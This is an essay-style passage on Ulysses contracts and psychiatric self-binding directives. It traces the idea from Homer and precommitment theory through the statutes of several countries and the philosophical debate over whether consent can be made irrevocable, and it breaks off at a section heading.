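# Ulysses contracts and advance authorisation of being overridden, in psychiatry and in politics

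## Authorising one's own override

In a Ulysses contract, a person tells others in advance to act against that person's later wishes. The psychiatric version is a self-binding directive, in which someone asks to be admitted to hospital or treated in a future mental health crisis, even if they refuse at the time. Clinicians and philosophers have discussed these directives mainly for addiction and for bipolar disorder, in which episodes of mania and depression alternate with periods of health.

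One early case arose in a drug study. J.S., a 24-year-old man with schizophrenia, took the antipsychotic Prolixin, which relieved his psychosis. According to the retelling in Futility Closet's *The Ulysses Contract*, it also gave him tardive dyskinesia, a progressive disorder that causes uncontrollable movements of the legs, arms and tongue. His therapist heard of an experimental programme that might reduce this side effect, and J.S. signed the consent forms. The programme began by withdrawing all his medication. Without Prolixin he became psychotic again and refused the experimental drug. The unit running the study asked its lawyer, who concluded that the signed forms could not outweigh this refusal, and the unit withdrew him. Once he was back on his antipsychotic and learned what had happened, J.S. begged for another chance.

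Morton Winston, Sally Winston, Paul Appelbaum and Nancy Rhoden published the case in the Hastings Center Report, a bioethics journal, as *Can a Subject Consent to a ‘Ulysses Contract’?* (1982). The case is hard because J.S. wanted the drug before and after his psychosis and refused it only while psychotic. But the lawyer's answer is easier to defend than it first looks, because J.S. had consented to take part in research, and a research subject can ordinarily withdraw at any time. In Futility Closet's account, he never tells the staff to ignore a later refusal, although anyone planning the study could have foreseen one. If he had given that instruction, the lawyer would have had to decide whether a person can authorise others to override him.

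### The mast and the crew

The name comes from Book 12 of Homer's *Odyssey*. Odysseus, whom the Romans called Ulysses, has to sail past the Sirens, whose song draws sailors to their deaths. He wants to hear the song and survive, so he has his crew plug their ears with beeswax and tie him to the mast. He also tells them in advance to ignore any later order to release him. In the verse translation that opens Synapsis' *Ulysses Contracts and the “Authentic Self”* (2023), he says: "if freedom I demand, / Be every fetter strain'd". When he hears the song, he struggles to get free, but the crew sail on.

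The plan depends on four elements. Odysseus foresees a change in himself, including what will cause it and what he will then want. He gives an instruction while he is still in a position to give one. He has an executor, the crew, who can resist his pleas. And the arrangement has an end point, which is explicit in the retelling in *Advance directives in patients with schizophrenia*, where the sailors are to ignore him until the ship has passed the Sirens' shores. Standing and Lawlor (2019), in *Ulysses Contracts in Psychiatric Care*, emphasise this last element. If Odysseus still wants to visit the Sirens once he can no longer hear them, he is free to turn round and go. Without an end point, he would have given his crew permanent control over him.

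Psychiatry can supply all four, but its executor is in a much less comfortable position. Wax keeps the crew from hearing the song or Odysseus, whereas a psychiatrist hears the patient's refusal. The psychiatrist also has to judge whether the foreseen change has happened, which the crew never had to do because the island was in plain sight. In his dissertation *Ulysses Contracts* (2002), Ryan Spellecy returned to Homer's text and defended the original arrangement as a protection of Odysseus' autonomy and plans. He found that modern contracts differ from it in ways that need their own justification.

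### Precommitment

Odysseus's manoeuvre is an instance of precommitment, which means limiting one's own later options because one expects to choose badly. The economist Robert Strotz formalised the idea in the mid-1950s, in an article on people whose plans change merely because time passes. Suppose, for example, that someone values a reward at its size divided by one plus the number of days until it arrives, and can have either 10 units on day 10 or 15 units on day 11. On day 0 the smaller reward is worth 10/11, or about 0.91, and the larger is worth 15/12, or 1.25, so the person plans to wait for the larger. On day 10 the smaller is worth 10 and the larger 15/2, or 7.5, so the person takes the smaller, despite having learned nothing new. Strotz thought that a person who can predict such a reversal could either make it impossible or adopt only plans they will later be willing to carry out.

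Thomas Schelling, another economist, collected the tricks people use to manage themselves in this way. The political theorist Jon Elster made the concept more precise in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), arguing that binding oneself requires setting some process going in the outside world.

That condition rules out a resolution. Someone who resolves to stop drinking has changed only an intention, and can drop it without consequence. A self-imposed penalty does change the world, but it leaves the option open, whereas the ropes around Odysseus remove it. Schelling described a clinic in Denver where people addicted to cocaine could deposit a self-incriminating letter, which the staff would post if a laboratory test showed that the writer had used the drug again. Cocaine remained available to them, but a positive test would now expose them. A nudge is gentler still. It changes how options appear,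 such as which one is the default or which one is at eye level, without removing any of them or attaching a real penalty to any.

Economists often count penalties as precommitment too, and the difference hardly matters for many purposes, but it matters for mania. Gergel and Owen (2015), in *Fluctuating capacity and advance decision-making in Bipolar Affective Disorder*, object to the stock examples of weak will, such as the savings account that charges for early withdrawals, or Elster's academic who takes his wife to a faculty party so that he will drink and flirt less. Both examples assume a person who has two conflicting desires at once and whom a penalty can still deter. In mania, they argue, the ordinary priorities that would make a penalty effective are absent. The objection has less force for addiction, where the craving and the wish to resist it often coexist, and where Elster and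 Schelling saw a use for self-binding.

### Four documents for one patient

Self-binding directives are a kind of advance directive, a set of instructions about medical care written while the author is able to decide, for a time when the author is not. Simpson, in *Psychiatric Advance Directives as an Instrument for Care and Justice*, credits Luis Kutner with beginning such planning more than fifty years ago. The best-known kind is the living will, which deals with the end of life, and some standard forms reflected that origin. In some American states, the standard form took effect only when a physician found a terminal condition or a persistent vegetative state (Veterans Health Administration, *Advance Directives for Mental Health*, 2008), so it was no use to somebody in a manic episode.

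In a psychiatric advance directive, a person can refuse or request treatments for a future mental health crisis, or name an agent to make decisions on their behalf. A self-binding directive is a special type of psychiatric advance directive. The case of a patient Gergel and Owen call P shows why someone might want one.

P is a 48-year-old former electrician with bipolar disorder who has been admitted to hospital about twenty times. When well, he keeps in close contact with his two grown-up children and pursues an interest in music. When manic, he lets strangers into his home and goes out to challenge crack dealers. During one episode his flat was stripped of everything, including the bed. His family recognise the early signs and report them, but at that stage P resists treatment and seems in control, so clinicians usually judge him to be below the threshold for compulsory care and step in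 only after things have become much worse. P complains that "they'll leave me on the street, to get worse and worse". For three years he has asked for compulsory treatment at the start of an episode. The last row of the table paraphrases that request, and the other rows show what he might have written instead.

| Document | How P's version might read | What it would do for him |
|---|---|---|
| Living will | "If I am permanently unconscious, do not keep me alive on a ventilator." | Nothing in a manic episode |
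| Psychiatric advance directive that refuses | "If I cannot decide for myself, do not give me the drug that made me ill last time." | Keeps one treatment away; cannot get him into hospital |
| Psychiatric advance directive that requests | "When I am manic I would like the ward I know and the medication that worked before." | Guides staff if he accepts care; gives them no power if he refuses it |
| Self-binding directive | "When I talk fast, become irritable and start preaching from the Bible, admit me under compulsion, even if I still seem partly in control." | Asks staff to act early and against his refusal |

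Doctors can honour a refusal by doing nothing, but to honour a request they need the patient to cooperate, and P knows that he will not. Naming an agent would not help much either, since in England, where P lives, the law on compulsory treatment gives agents no formal role.

*Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* identifies two features that set the self-binding directive apart. The patient agrees in advance to involuntary admission or treatment, and cannot revoke the directive in the circumstances for which it was written. The paper adds that the directive is a joint product, also signed by a member of the treatment team, whereas a patient can draft an ordinary psychiatric advance directive alone. Under the definition in *Ulysses contracts in psychiatry*, the patient may also arrange for admission even when the legal test of dangerousness is not met, which is the point that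 matters most to P.

This reverses the usual purpose of psychiatric advance directives. Their supporters commonly hope to reduce coercion by recording what has helped in past crises. P says that he hates being detained, but he asks for more coercion, and sooner, because he thinks the alternative is worse. Gergel and Owen also cite the American clinical psychologist Kay Jamison, who has bipolar disorder. After surviving a suicide attempt, she wrote an agreement requesting hospital admission and electroconvulsive therapy if the same state returned, even if she was unwilling at the time.

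### What it means to be able to decide

Much depends on whether the person refusing treatment is able to make that decision. Decision-making capacity, which many writers call competence, is the ability to understand the information a decision requires, retain it, weigh it and communicate a choice. The encyclopaedia entry *Mentally Disabled and Mentally Ill Persons* explains that capacity is specific to a decision, so someone can be competent to make one kind of decision and not another. During an episode, P might be able to choose his lunch but unable to decide about going into hospital.

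A psychiatric diagnosis does not by itself show that someone is incompetent to decide about treatment. Lundahl, Helgesson and Juth (2020), in *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder*, cite the MacArthur Treatment Competence Study of the 1990s, in which most patients with schizophrenia or depression were competent to do so. But a person can also reason fluently and still not be competent. According to Gergel and Owen, people in mania typically lose insight into being ill and the ability to apply to themselves information that they understand well enough in the abstract. P describes the experience: "everything seems so real you think that you are well". He could presumably explain what mania is while denying that he had it. The loss is usually gradual and it reverses when the episode ends, so the same person can look back on both states and compare them,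 which someone with advancing dementia can never do.

Standing and Lawlor use capacity to distinguish two situations that people tend to group together as "Ulysses contracts". In disparity precommitment, a competent person makes arrangements for a time when they expect to be incompetent. In parity precommitment, the person expects to still be competent when the arrangements apply. Disparity cases are much less controversial, because few people think a refusal made without capacity should always prevail.

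*Ulysses Contract* (Ford and Dudzinski 2025), published in a collection subtitled *Cases that Haunt Us*, describes a comparable case without mental illness. A 24-year-old man with quadriplegia depended on a ventilator and had serious pressure ulcers. He wanted to live, but he declined turning and dressing changes for up to a week, and the ulcers grew worse. An ethics consultant negotiated a contract under which staff would turn him and change his dressings once a day, even if he objected. He had full capacity when he agreed, and nobody expected him to lose it before he next objected. Staff were therefore going to overrule a competent man because of his earlier agreement.

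P's request does not fit neatly into either situation. He wants help at the start of an episode, when it will do the most good but when he is also most likely still to have capacity, or to appear to.

### The first debate

*Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* dates the promotion of the idea in psychiatry to the 1970s, while Gergel and Owen date the first discussions to the early 1980s. Psychiatrists and lawyers were then arguing about whether the state should detain patients at all. Thomas Szasz, who wanted to abolish involuntary hospitalisation, proposed a "psychiatric will", while Culver and Gert (1981), in *The Morality of Involuntary Hospitalization*, observed that most of the disagreement was about how wide the grounds for detention should be. According to Lundahl and colleagues, Culver and Gert discussed Ulysses contracts for people with recurrent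 mania. Howell, Diamond and Wikler answered the charge of paternalism by arguing that a clinician who refused to make such a contract with a willing patient would infringe that patient's liberty. Dresser, a legal scholar, replied at length in *Ulysses and the Psychiatrists* (1982), an article on the "voluntary commitment contract". She and the philosopher Ruth Macklin saw a basic legal problem in treating a first consent as absolutely binding on a patient who is now resisting. Others warned that staff might be liable whichever wish they followed, a worry that the lawyer in J.S.'s case would have recognised. Ulysses contracts were slow to enter practice, and Haber (1987), in *The Freedom to be Psychotic*, still listed them among "recent and rather novel proposals".

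Defenders of self-binding directives hold that people who have lived through several episodes, and know the harm those episodes did them, are entitled to decide how others should treat them in the next one. Opponents hold that an earlier signature cannot override a present refusal by the person whom staff are about to detain and medicate, least of all while that person still has capacity. The same dispute arises in politics when citizens authorise an institution in advance to set aside a later majority's decision in a named domain.

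## How statutes let people bind themselves to treatment

Legislatures have dealt with this dispute piecemeal, by deciding who must sign a directive, what must happen before anyone may act on it, and how its author can revoke it. P's request is a good test of these laws because it is so demanding. He wants to be admitted to hospital at the start of an episode, before he has plainly lost capacity and even if he refuses at the time. None of the laws in Vermont, Washington State, the Netherlands, Germany or England allows all of this, and they differ in which parts they leave out.

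### Vermont: an agent who can overrule the author

Vermont's rules are in *Advance Directives for Health Care, Disposition of Remains, and Surrogate Decision Making*, part of title 18 of the state's statutes. Generally, nobody may give or withhold care over a patient's objection. One exception is for emergencies, when a patient without capacity will die or suffer serious and irreversible injury unless treated within 24 hours. The other is § 9707(h), which lets people write a directive that gives an agent the power to overrule them.

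P would begin with an ordinary advance directive. He signs and dates it, and two adult witnesses affirm that he seemed to understand it and to be free from pressure. His children may not act as witnesses, but one of them can be his agent. The law bars his doctor from being his agent, as it does any health care provider of his.

The override provision has several more requirements. P's agent, say his daughter, must accept in writing the responsibility of authorising treatment over his objection. One of P's clinicians must sign a statement that P appeared to understand the benefits, risks and alternatives of the treatments he is agreeing to. Someone outside his medical care must then explain to him what the provision does, and certify that he appeared to understand the explanation and to be under no duress. This person can be a lawyer, an ombudsman, a mental health patient representative or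 a designee of the probate court. If P is in hospital when he signs, the explainer must be independent of the hospital and cannot be a relative or close friend. The first time P makes such a provision, the clinician and the explainer must both see him in person, though not together. For later versions, a video link is enough.

The text must list the treatments and state that P wants them even if he objects at the time. He must also acknowledge that he is knowingly and voluntarily giving up any right to refuse or demand treatment while he lacks capacity, and that a clinician will judge his capacity. He may also authorise his daughter to consent to his "voluntary hospitalization", even though he may be resisting admission by then. As many as six people sign in the process.

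Some months later P starts talking fast and preaching from the Bible, but nothing happens yet. Vermont lets people choose any circumstance to trigger their agent's ordinary authority, even one unrelated to capacity, but the override provision takes effect only when P's clinician and a second clinician have determined that he lacks capacity. Their determination must include specific findings about the cause, nature and likely duration of the incapacity. It must also follow a conversation with a relative or friend, if one is reasonably available, and reasonable efforts to notify P and his daughter.

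A person passes the test of capacity if he has a basic understanding of his diagnosed condition, the benefits and risks of the proposed care, and the alternatives to it. This low standard protects patients from doctors who are too quick to overrule them, but it also delays the help that P wants. In early mania, he could probably recite what his medication does. Whether he passed would then depend largely on how the clinicians treated his belief that he was well, since a man who denies having a condition may not have a basic understanding of it.

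Once the clinicians agree, P's daughter, as his agent, decides whether to authorise treatment. The directive does not authorise it on its own. She must consult him as far as possible and try to determine what he would have wanted, based on his written instructions, anything he has told her since, and his values. She may not consider her own interests or beliefs. If she authorises the treatment, the clinician must follow her instruction unless doing so would break the criminal law or professional standards. A clinician with a moral objection must help transfer P to someone who will follow it, and care for him in the meantime. If neither she nor an alternate agent is available, or if she does not authorise treatment, the provision gives staff no authority.

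The revocation rules make this a self-binding directive. A person without capacity can revoke most parts of a Vermont directive by telling his clinician or tearing it up, but not the override provision. P can still dispute the finding that he lacks capacity. He can ask for a re-examination, and he can petition the probate court if he has either a clinician who disagrees with the finding or a sworn account of his attempts to get a second opinion. His daughter's authority has no maximum number of days under the law and ends when a clinician determines that he has recovered capacity.

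The same provision also lets an author who has had a bad experience with a drug empower an agent to withhold it, even if the author demands it during a crisis.

### Washington: choosing whether to keep a way out

Vermont imposes most of its requirements when a person signs a directive, while Washington makes signing easy and applies its checks at hospital admission. The Washington State Legislature's *Mental Health Advance Directives* (2023), chapter 71.32 of the state's code, dates from 2003 and does not require a clinician to assess a person who writes a directive. The person signs before a notary, or before two adults who know him personally and declare that he did not appear incapacitated or under undue influence. The law presumes that adults have capacity. Since 2021 it has also allowed people aged 13 to 17 to make a directive if they can show that they are capable of making informed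 decisions about their care, and it covers addiction as well as mental illness.

In Washington, every directive must state whether the author wants to be able to revoke it while incapacitated. The legislature required this because it found that people with these disorders disagree about whether they want that option. An author who loses capacity can revoke the directive only if he chose that option when signing it. This neatly resolves one part of the dispute, since the state doesn't have to decide which wish deserves more respect in general. But it makes one tick on a form very important, and Washington, unlike Vermont, doesn't require anyone to explain the choice to the person making it.

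The standard form lets the author choose whether the directive takes effect on signing, on incapacity, or when particular symptoms or behaviours appear. P could therefore list his fast speech and preaching as triggers. But those symptoms alone would not let a hospital admit him over his refusal. A physician, physician assistant or psychiatric nurse practitioner on the hospital's staff must evaluate him and determine, together with another professional, that he is incapacitated. If he has named an agent, the hospital needs the agent's informed consent. The clinician must also document that P needs inpatient evaluation or treatment and that no less restrictive setting would do. If the admitting clinician is not a psychiatric specialist, a mental health or addiction professional must fully assess him within 24 hours.

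The law sets deadlines for these checks. Once someone asks for a first finding on capacity, the professionals have 48 hours to make it, and during that time they may not treat P without his present consent unless some other law allows it. After admission they must reassess him within 120 hours, or sooner if he appears to have recovered. If they miss one of these deadlines, P counts as having capacity and can refuse. He may also ask a court to make the finding, or to order his release.

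Consent in a directive can authorise an inpatient stay of at most 14 days in any 21-day period. After that, the hospital must release the patient "during reasonable daylight hours" unless the patient agrees to stay or the state detains them under its ordinary commitment law.

Fourteen days might be enough to interrupt an episode of mania, but P may well leave sooner. Washington law classes his admission as voluntary. His written choices generally prevail over what he says on the ward, but staff must discharge him if he both asks to leave and shows by his actions that he wants to. They may not restrain him to stop him leaving. They can only turn to the commitment law, which also applies to people who never wrote a directive.

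The directive still has some practical value. It can get a reluctant patient admitted, and it protects staff from liability if they treat him in good faith despite his refusal. Some patients who protest on arrival presumably settle once admitted. But a P determined to leave would be out within hours. He also could not insist on a bed, because a directive creates no entitlement to treatment. A hospital can decline to follow one if the requested care is unavailable or falls below the accepted standard.

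### The Netherlands: a trigger of one's own, and a judge

Dutch law comes closer to what P asks for in one respect, because it lets him write the activation condition himself. Article 4 of the Compulsory Mental Health Care Act (*Wet verplichte geestelijke gezondheidszorg*, or Wvggz), in effect since 2020, provides for self-binding directives. A person who is able to judge his own interests draws up the directive with the clinician responsible for his care. He describes the circumstances in which he wants compulsory care, what that care should be and how long it may last. P can draw on his experience of about twenty admissions when he writes the condition, and the clinician can object if it is too vague to apply.

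The general Dutch test for compulsion is also wider than P might expect. It is based on serious harm, which under the Act includes severe financial damage and social ruin as well as danger to life or health. The episode in which strangers emptied P's flat would be relevant evidence.

But the directive cannot start care by itself. The public prosecutor has to apply to a court for a care authorisation, and a judge has to grant it, which can take more than four weeks. In that time a manic episode can do most of the damage the directive was supposed to prevent. If P deteriorates before the court decides, the mayor can order a crisis measure of up to three days, but this requires an immediate threat of serious harm and is available to people without a directive too. P would again have to wait until things got bad, which is his complaint about England. The delay may partly explain why self-binding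 directives remain rare in the Netherlands.

A reform drafted in 2025 would let care under a self-binding directive start sooner, but the earlier start would leave the patient more dependent on the treating clinicians' judgement, at least for the first days. A Dutch judge examines the case before anyone uses force, whereas a court in Vermont or Washington becomes involved only if somebody brings the case to it, which is hard for a person in the middle of a manic episode to do.

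### Germany: binding directives, unchanged thresholds

German law gives advance directives more force than most legal systems do, but it still offers P very little. Under section 1827 of the Civil Code, an adult able to consent can state in writing which examinations and treatments he accepts or refuses, without involving a doctor, lawyer or witness. If his instructions fit the situation that later arises, his legal representative must ensure that others follow them.

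Sections 1831 and 1832, however, set separate conditions for compulsion. A representative can place P in a closed ward only with a court's approval. Either there must be a danger that his illness will lead him to kill himself or considerably damage his health, or he must need treatment to avert serious damage to his health, be unable to have it without the placement, and be unable to see that he needs it because he is ill. Forced treatment must be consistent with the wishes in his directive and needs a further approval, which lasts at most six weeks unless the court renews it.

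So P's directive can support compulsory treatment that already meets the legal conditions, and it can rule out a drug. It cannot lower those conditions so that compulsory treatment can start in the first week of fast talking and irritability. Losing his furniture would not meet them either, because these sections concern dangers to his life and health.

An advance refusal can do much more than an advance request. In 2021 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held that the state may not force treatment on a detained patient for his own protection if he validly refused it while competent, although it may still act to protect other people. Germans can therefore bind psychiatrists fairly tightly to stay away, but cannot bind them to intervene early. One argument for the difference is that a mistaken refusal leaves a person ill, whereas a mistaken request ends with staff holding down someone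 who does not want to be touched, and the law has traditionally been warier of the second mistake. P, whose illness leads him to challenge crack dealers, would reply that leaving him ill is not obviously the smaller harm.

The German Civil Code allows a person to revoke an advance directive at any time and without formality. Lawyers disagree about whether someone who has lost capacity can still do so, and a self-binding directive would bind only if they cannot.

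### England and Wales: advance choice documents

The UK Government has considered letting people in England consent in advance to psychiatric admission. It asked about this in a consultation on mental health law, and its published response, *Reforming the Mental Health Act*, has a chapter on the question. According to the law firm Mills & Reeve, respondents worried about the safeguards in the existing Act and about aftercare under section 117. A patient detained for treatment can challenge the detention before a tribunal and is entitled to free aftercare on leaving hospital. Someone admitted on the basis of earlier consent would count as an informal patient, and could be just as unable to leave while having neither protection.

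Parliament settled for a milder measure in section 44 of the *Mental Health Act 2025*, which introduces the advance choice document. This is a written statement of a person's "decisions, wishes or feelings" about matters that may arise if staff later consider admitting them, or detain or treat them, for a mental disorder. The person must have capacity when making the statement, which concerns a time when they lack capacity on the matter in question. The section does not require a particular form or witnesses.

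Nearly all the duties in section 44 fall on health bodies and concern making the document. NHS England, the regional boards that plan health services, and the Welsh health boards must arrange for people to receive information and help, including a conversation with someone suitably qualified. They must have regard to the particular benefits of making a document within 12 months of leaving hospital, which is sensible because people remember most clearly then what went wrong. But each body makes such arrangements "as it considers appropriate", and the section does not make the finished document binding.

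P could therefore write down exactly what he told Gergel and Owen, and a psychiatrist could read it, take it seriously and still decide that he did not meet the grounds for detention. The document might well influence that decision, because a detailed account of earlier episodes is evidence of what is likely to happen next, but it would give the psychiatrist no new powers. Other parts of the 2025 Act may even make P's position worse, because they tighten the grounds for detention, so doctors will have to show a risk of serious harm.

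The health service's duty under section 44 to help people write these statements is not yet in force. Mental Health Law Online's *Legislation. Mental Health Act 2025* lists the few provisions that began when the Act became law in late 2025 or on 18 February 2026, and section 44 is not among them. The same site's *Legislation. Mental Health Act 2025 (Commencement No. 1) Regulations 2026* covers two more, sections 51 and 52, which took effect on 6 April. The law firm Kennedys, in *The UK Mental Health Act 2025*, expects the first major phase of reform in 2027. People can already write such statements without this help, and some do.

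### AGNI: consent without capacity

On 2 June 2026 the Supreme Court changed the legal meaning of consent to confinement, in a case that concerned care homes and supported housing more than psychiatric wards. Article 5 of the European Convention on Human Rights forbids states to deprive people of liberty without a lawful procedure. Under the "acid test" the court adopted in Cheshire West in 2014, people were deprived of liberty if they were under continuous supervision and control and were not free to leave. Lawyers also took the ruling to mean that people without the capacity to decide where to live could never validly consent to such an arrangement, however happy they were with it. Every such arrangement therefore needed formal authorisation. 39 Essex Chambers' *Mental Capacity Report* (2026) puts the number of requests for authorisation in the previous year at 365,000, against an official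 estimate of 21,000 when the scheme began.

Northern Ireland's health minister wanted to issue a code of practice under which people without capacity could consent by expressing their wishes and feelings. The Attorney General for Northern Ireland asked the UK Supreme Court whether this would be lawful, in a case known as AGNI. All seven justices said yes and overruled Cheshire West, according to the court's summary of the judgment, *A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland* (2026). Judges and care staff now have to look at the whole situation, including the type, duration and effects of the restrictions. A person without capacity can give or withhold "valid consent" to confinement if he has a basic awareness of his living arrangements and can communicate whether he is happy with them. Nobody may infer consent where there is serious doubt about his attitude.

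MEG, one of the people in the 2014 case, shows how low this threshold is. She lived in a small residential home run by the health service, where she took tranquillising medication and staff sometimes restrained her. *The Attorney General for Northern Ireland's Reference (Deprivation of Liberty)* (Kelly, Butler-Cole and Ruck Keene, 2026) reports that the justices found she was happy enough there to count as consenting, and did not think her outbursts showed otherwise. The charities Mind, Mencap and the National Autistic Society, which took part in the case, had argued that people who lack the capacity to consent to their care arrangements cannot validly consent to them.

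This kind of consent takes an arrangement outside article 5, so nobody has to authorise a deprivation of liberty, but it does not license treatment. 39 Essex Chambers point out that under domestic law, if a person lacks capacity to decide something, others still cannot infer his consent and have to decide in his best interests.

The justices also held that a person without capacity can withhold consent, and this half of the ruling matters more for self-binding directives. If he shows that he does not accept his situation, they held, others should respect that view, and where the circumstances amount to detention, the state is usually depriving him of liberty. A manic P shouting to be let out of a locked ward would almost certainly fall under this rule, whatever he had signed. His doctors could still keep him there, but they would need a lawful procedure for detention and could not rely on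 his agreement.

It is unclear whether his earlier signature could be the valid consent. The code that prompted the case dealt with "current wishes and feelings", and neither the court's summary nor the detailed account by Kelly and colleagues mentions a ruling on consent given in advance. The justices' reasoning seems to count against it, because they tied consent to how a person understands and experiences his situation. But they distinguished this consent from a waiver of Convention rights, which has to be free and fully informed and requires legal capacity. A carefully made directive is much more like such a waiver than like MEG's contentment. Whether such a waiver could remain valid after the person later refuses is still open.

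The court also suggested that if a person cannot express any view at all, the view of someone with authority to decide for him may sometimes count instead. 39 Essex Chambers ask whether that could extend to an attorney the person appointed in advance. Even if it did, it would not help P, because he expresses his views at length during a manic episode.

Official guidance gives earlier wishes a role, but mostly when they support refusal. The Department of Health and Social Care's *UK Supreme Court 2026 judgment on what constitutes a deprivation of liberty* (2026) asks assessors to consider whether a person's earlier wishes or past behaviour could indicate an objection to the present arrangements. It has no matching instruction for a person who earlier asked that such an objection be ignored. The law is still settling. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *AGNI resources* (2026) notes that lower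 courts have begun to apply the ruling, and that Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights questioned the government about it in July and sent further questions after a reply in September.

### Hargrave v. Vermont: the state against a refusal

The 2025 Act will also affect people who use a directive to refuse treatment. Once the relevant section is in force, doctors in England and Wales will still be able to give certain psychiatric treatments to a patient who lacks capacity and has validly refused them in advance, but they will need a compelling reason and a second opinion. Vermont once had a law with a similar purpose, but a patient successfully challenged it in court.

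Nancy Hargrave had paranoid schizophrenia and had spent several periods in Vermont State Hospital. In 1999, while competent, she signed a durable power of attorney for health care, the form of advance directive that Vermont then used. In it she named an agent and refused all psychiatric medication. Under Act 114, a state law from 1998, a court had to respect such a refusal for 45 days if the state wanted to medicate a patient it had committed to hospital. If the patient had not improved significantly by then, the court could set the directive aside and order the drugs.

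Hargrave sued under the Americans with Disabilities Act, which forbids public bodies to discriminate against disabled people, and in 2003 a federal appeals court ruled in her favour. Vermont let any competent adult refuse treatment in advance, but it allowed this kind of override only for the directives of people it had committed because of mental illness. A cancer patient who had refused chemotherapy in the same type of document faced no 45-day limit. The state argued that committed patients were dangerous and so fell outside the Act's protection. The judges replied that Vermont could commit people who endangered only themselves, and that someone who was dangerous when committed might no longer be so when the hospital applied to medicate her.

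Hargrave, like P, wanted a choice made while competent to govern what happens in a crisis. Her victory would not help him much, because the court decided the case on equal treatment. It gave nobody a right to have a directive carried out, only a right not to have it set aside on discriminatory grounds. Her directive also refused treatment rather than requesting it. Even the protection she won was incomplete, because Vermont could still commit her, and a patient whose directive rules out medication may spend longer in hospital.

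Two years after the ruling, Vermont's legislature enacted the present chapter on advance directives. Under § 9707(h), someone who shares Hargrave's views can now go further than Hargrave did and write a directive that has an agent refuse the drugs even if the person asks for them while lacking capacity.

| Law | Who signs | What activates it | Who may act | Time limit | Can the author revoke in a crisis? |
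|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vermont, § 9707(h) | Author, two witnesses, agent, clinician, independent explainer | Two clinicians find incapacity | Clinicians, if the agent authorises it | None fixed; the agent's power ends when capacity returns | Not without capacity |
| Washington, chapter 71.32 (admission over refusal) | Author, with a notary or two witnesses | Two professionals find incapacity, and no less restrictive setting would do | Hospital staff, with the consent of the agent if there is one | 14 days in any 21, or until the author asks and acts to leave | Without capacity, only if the author chose that option at signing |
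| Netherlands, Wvggz article 4 | Author and responsible clinician | The circumstances the author described, plus a court authorisation | Care staff, under the court's authorisation | The directive states a maximum | Not without capacity |
| Germany, Civil Code sections 1827, 1831 and 1832 | Author alone | The directive fits the situation; compulsion also needs the statutory grounds and court approval | Legal representative and doctors | Six weeks for each approval of forced treatment | Yes, informally; lawyers dispute whether this requires capacity |
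| England and Wales, Mental Health Act 2025, section 44 | Author alone, with help if wanted | Incapacity when staff consider admission, detention or treatment | Nobody gains a new power | None | The section has no rule |

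## Whether consent can be made irrevocable

These legal differences reflect a disagreement about what P is doing when he signs. Under Vermont law, he gives up a right and lets his daughter decide, while under Dutch law he settles terms with his clinician. Others describe signing as advance consent, or as a promise to oneself. The description matters because each has its own rules about who can undo it.

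| What P does by signing | Who could release him | What his later "no" does |
|---|---|---|
| Consents in advance | P alone, at any time | Ends the consent, unless his state of mind makes the "no" defective |
| Waives his right to refuse | Nobody during the episode; P can reclaim the right when well | Nothing, because he has given up the right it would exercise |
| Makes a promise to himself | P, because he also received the promise | Releases him |
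| Makes a contract with his clinician | P and the clinician together | Breaks the contract, which may not entitle anyone to use force |
| Appoints an agent | The agent, or P once he is well | Gives the agent something to weigh |

Most patients and doctors would probably call a Ulysses contract consent, and Latha (2010), in *The Noncompliant Patient in Psychiatry*, notes that several authors have proposed such contracts as "consent-in-advance". Consent permits acts that would otherwise wrong a person, such as a surgeon's cut. But it normally lasts only as long as the person keeps giving it, so P's signature would lose its force once he objected, which is when he would need it.

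A waiver is meant to make consent irrevocable. The patient gives up his claim that doctors leave his body alone, and also his power to reassert that claim during an episode. People do this with property all the time, since someone who gives away a bicycle cannot demand it back the following week. It is much less clear whether anyone can give up claims over his own body in this way.

P can release himself from a promise to himself whenever he likes, because the person who receives a promise can release the person who made it. He is better protected if someone else makes the promise. *Can Consent Be Irrevocable?* (Sun, 2025) retells a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a young nobleman with socialist ideals expects to inherit a fortune and to grow more conservative with age. He signs a document that will give the inheritance to the peasants, gives his wife the sole power to revoke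 it, and makes her promise never to do so. In middle age he asks her to revoke it. He received the promise, so he ought to be able to release her from it, but Parfit thought she might plausibly see herself as committed to two different people. P's psychiatrist would be in an easier position than the wife, because the nobleman never changes back, whereas P will be well again within weeks or months and will want an explanation if the promise was broken.

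If P has made a contract, he cannot end it alone, but he and his clinician can end it together. They might well do so if P is manic and the psychiatrist has no free beds. When someone breaks a contract for personal services, courts also tend to award money rather than compel performance. Sun cites another philosopher, Hallie Liberto, who holds that a promise of sex is genuine, but that whoever receives it has a duty to release the person who made it. A clinician may likewise have a duty to release a patient from a contract to submit to an injection.

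Appointing an agent is useful in practice because somebody who knows P can look at the actual episode before deciding. But it doesn't settle whether the agent's decision has any authority. The agent's authority comes from P, so if P cannot authorise others to override him, he cannot authorise his daughter to do it either.

### The withdrawal objection

The main objection to self-binding directives has two premises and a conclusion:

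1. Consent to interference with one's body is valid only while one can withdraw it.
2. A self-binding directive removes the power to withdraw.
3. So a self-binding directive does not give valid consent.

Sun defends the first premise, starting from a video that went viral in 2013. A woman named Jessica stands on a cliff, about to swing into a canyon on a rope. She repeatedly tells her boyfriend, Clayton, that she does not want to jump or be pushed. He pushes her and laughs. Jessica later said in an interview that she had told him earlier that day to push her if she could not jump, and that she was glad he had. Sun thinks Clayton still seriously wronged her, and that her gladness no more excuses him than a patient's delight with his new nose would excuse a surgeon who reshaped it against his express wishes.

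One of Sun's arguments is that people don't know enough about their future selves to give irrevocable consent. Someone can know everything about a dress and still be in no position to agree to wear it, unaltered, in a year's time, because her body or her taste may change. Jessica likewise could not know how she would feel on the edge. This is a good argument against letting people bind themselves before their first episode, but a much weaker one against letting P do so, because he has a fair idea from past admissions of what he will say at the next one.

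Sun's other argument rests on bodily integrity and does not depend on what the person knew when she wrote the instruction. On Sun's account, autonomy favours what a person endorses when calm, which would be the earlier instruction. Bodily integrity, however, concerns how a person experiences her body at a particular moment, and someone who is terrified or deluded still experiences force. This is why children and people with dementia should keep some control over what others do to their bodies, even though they cannot make autonomous choices. Consent exists partly to protect bodily integrity, so Sun concludes that nobody has the authority to take this protection away from her future self.

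### Anaesthesia, research and childbirth

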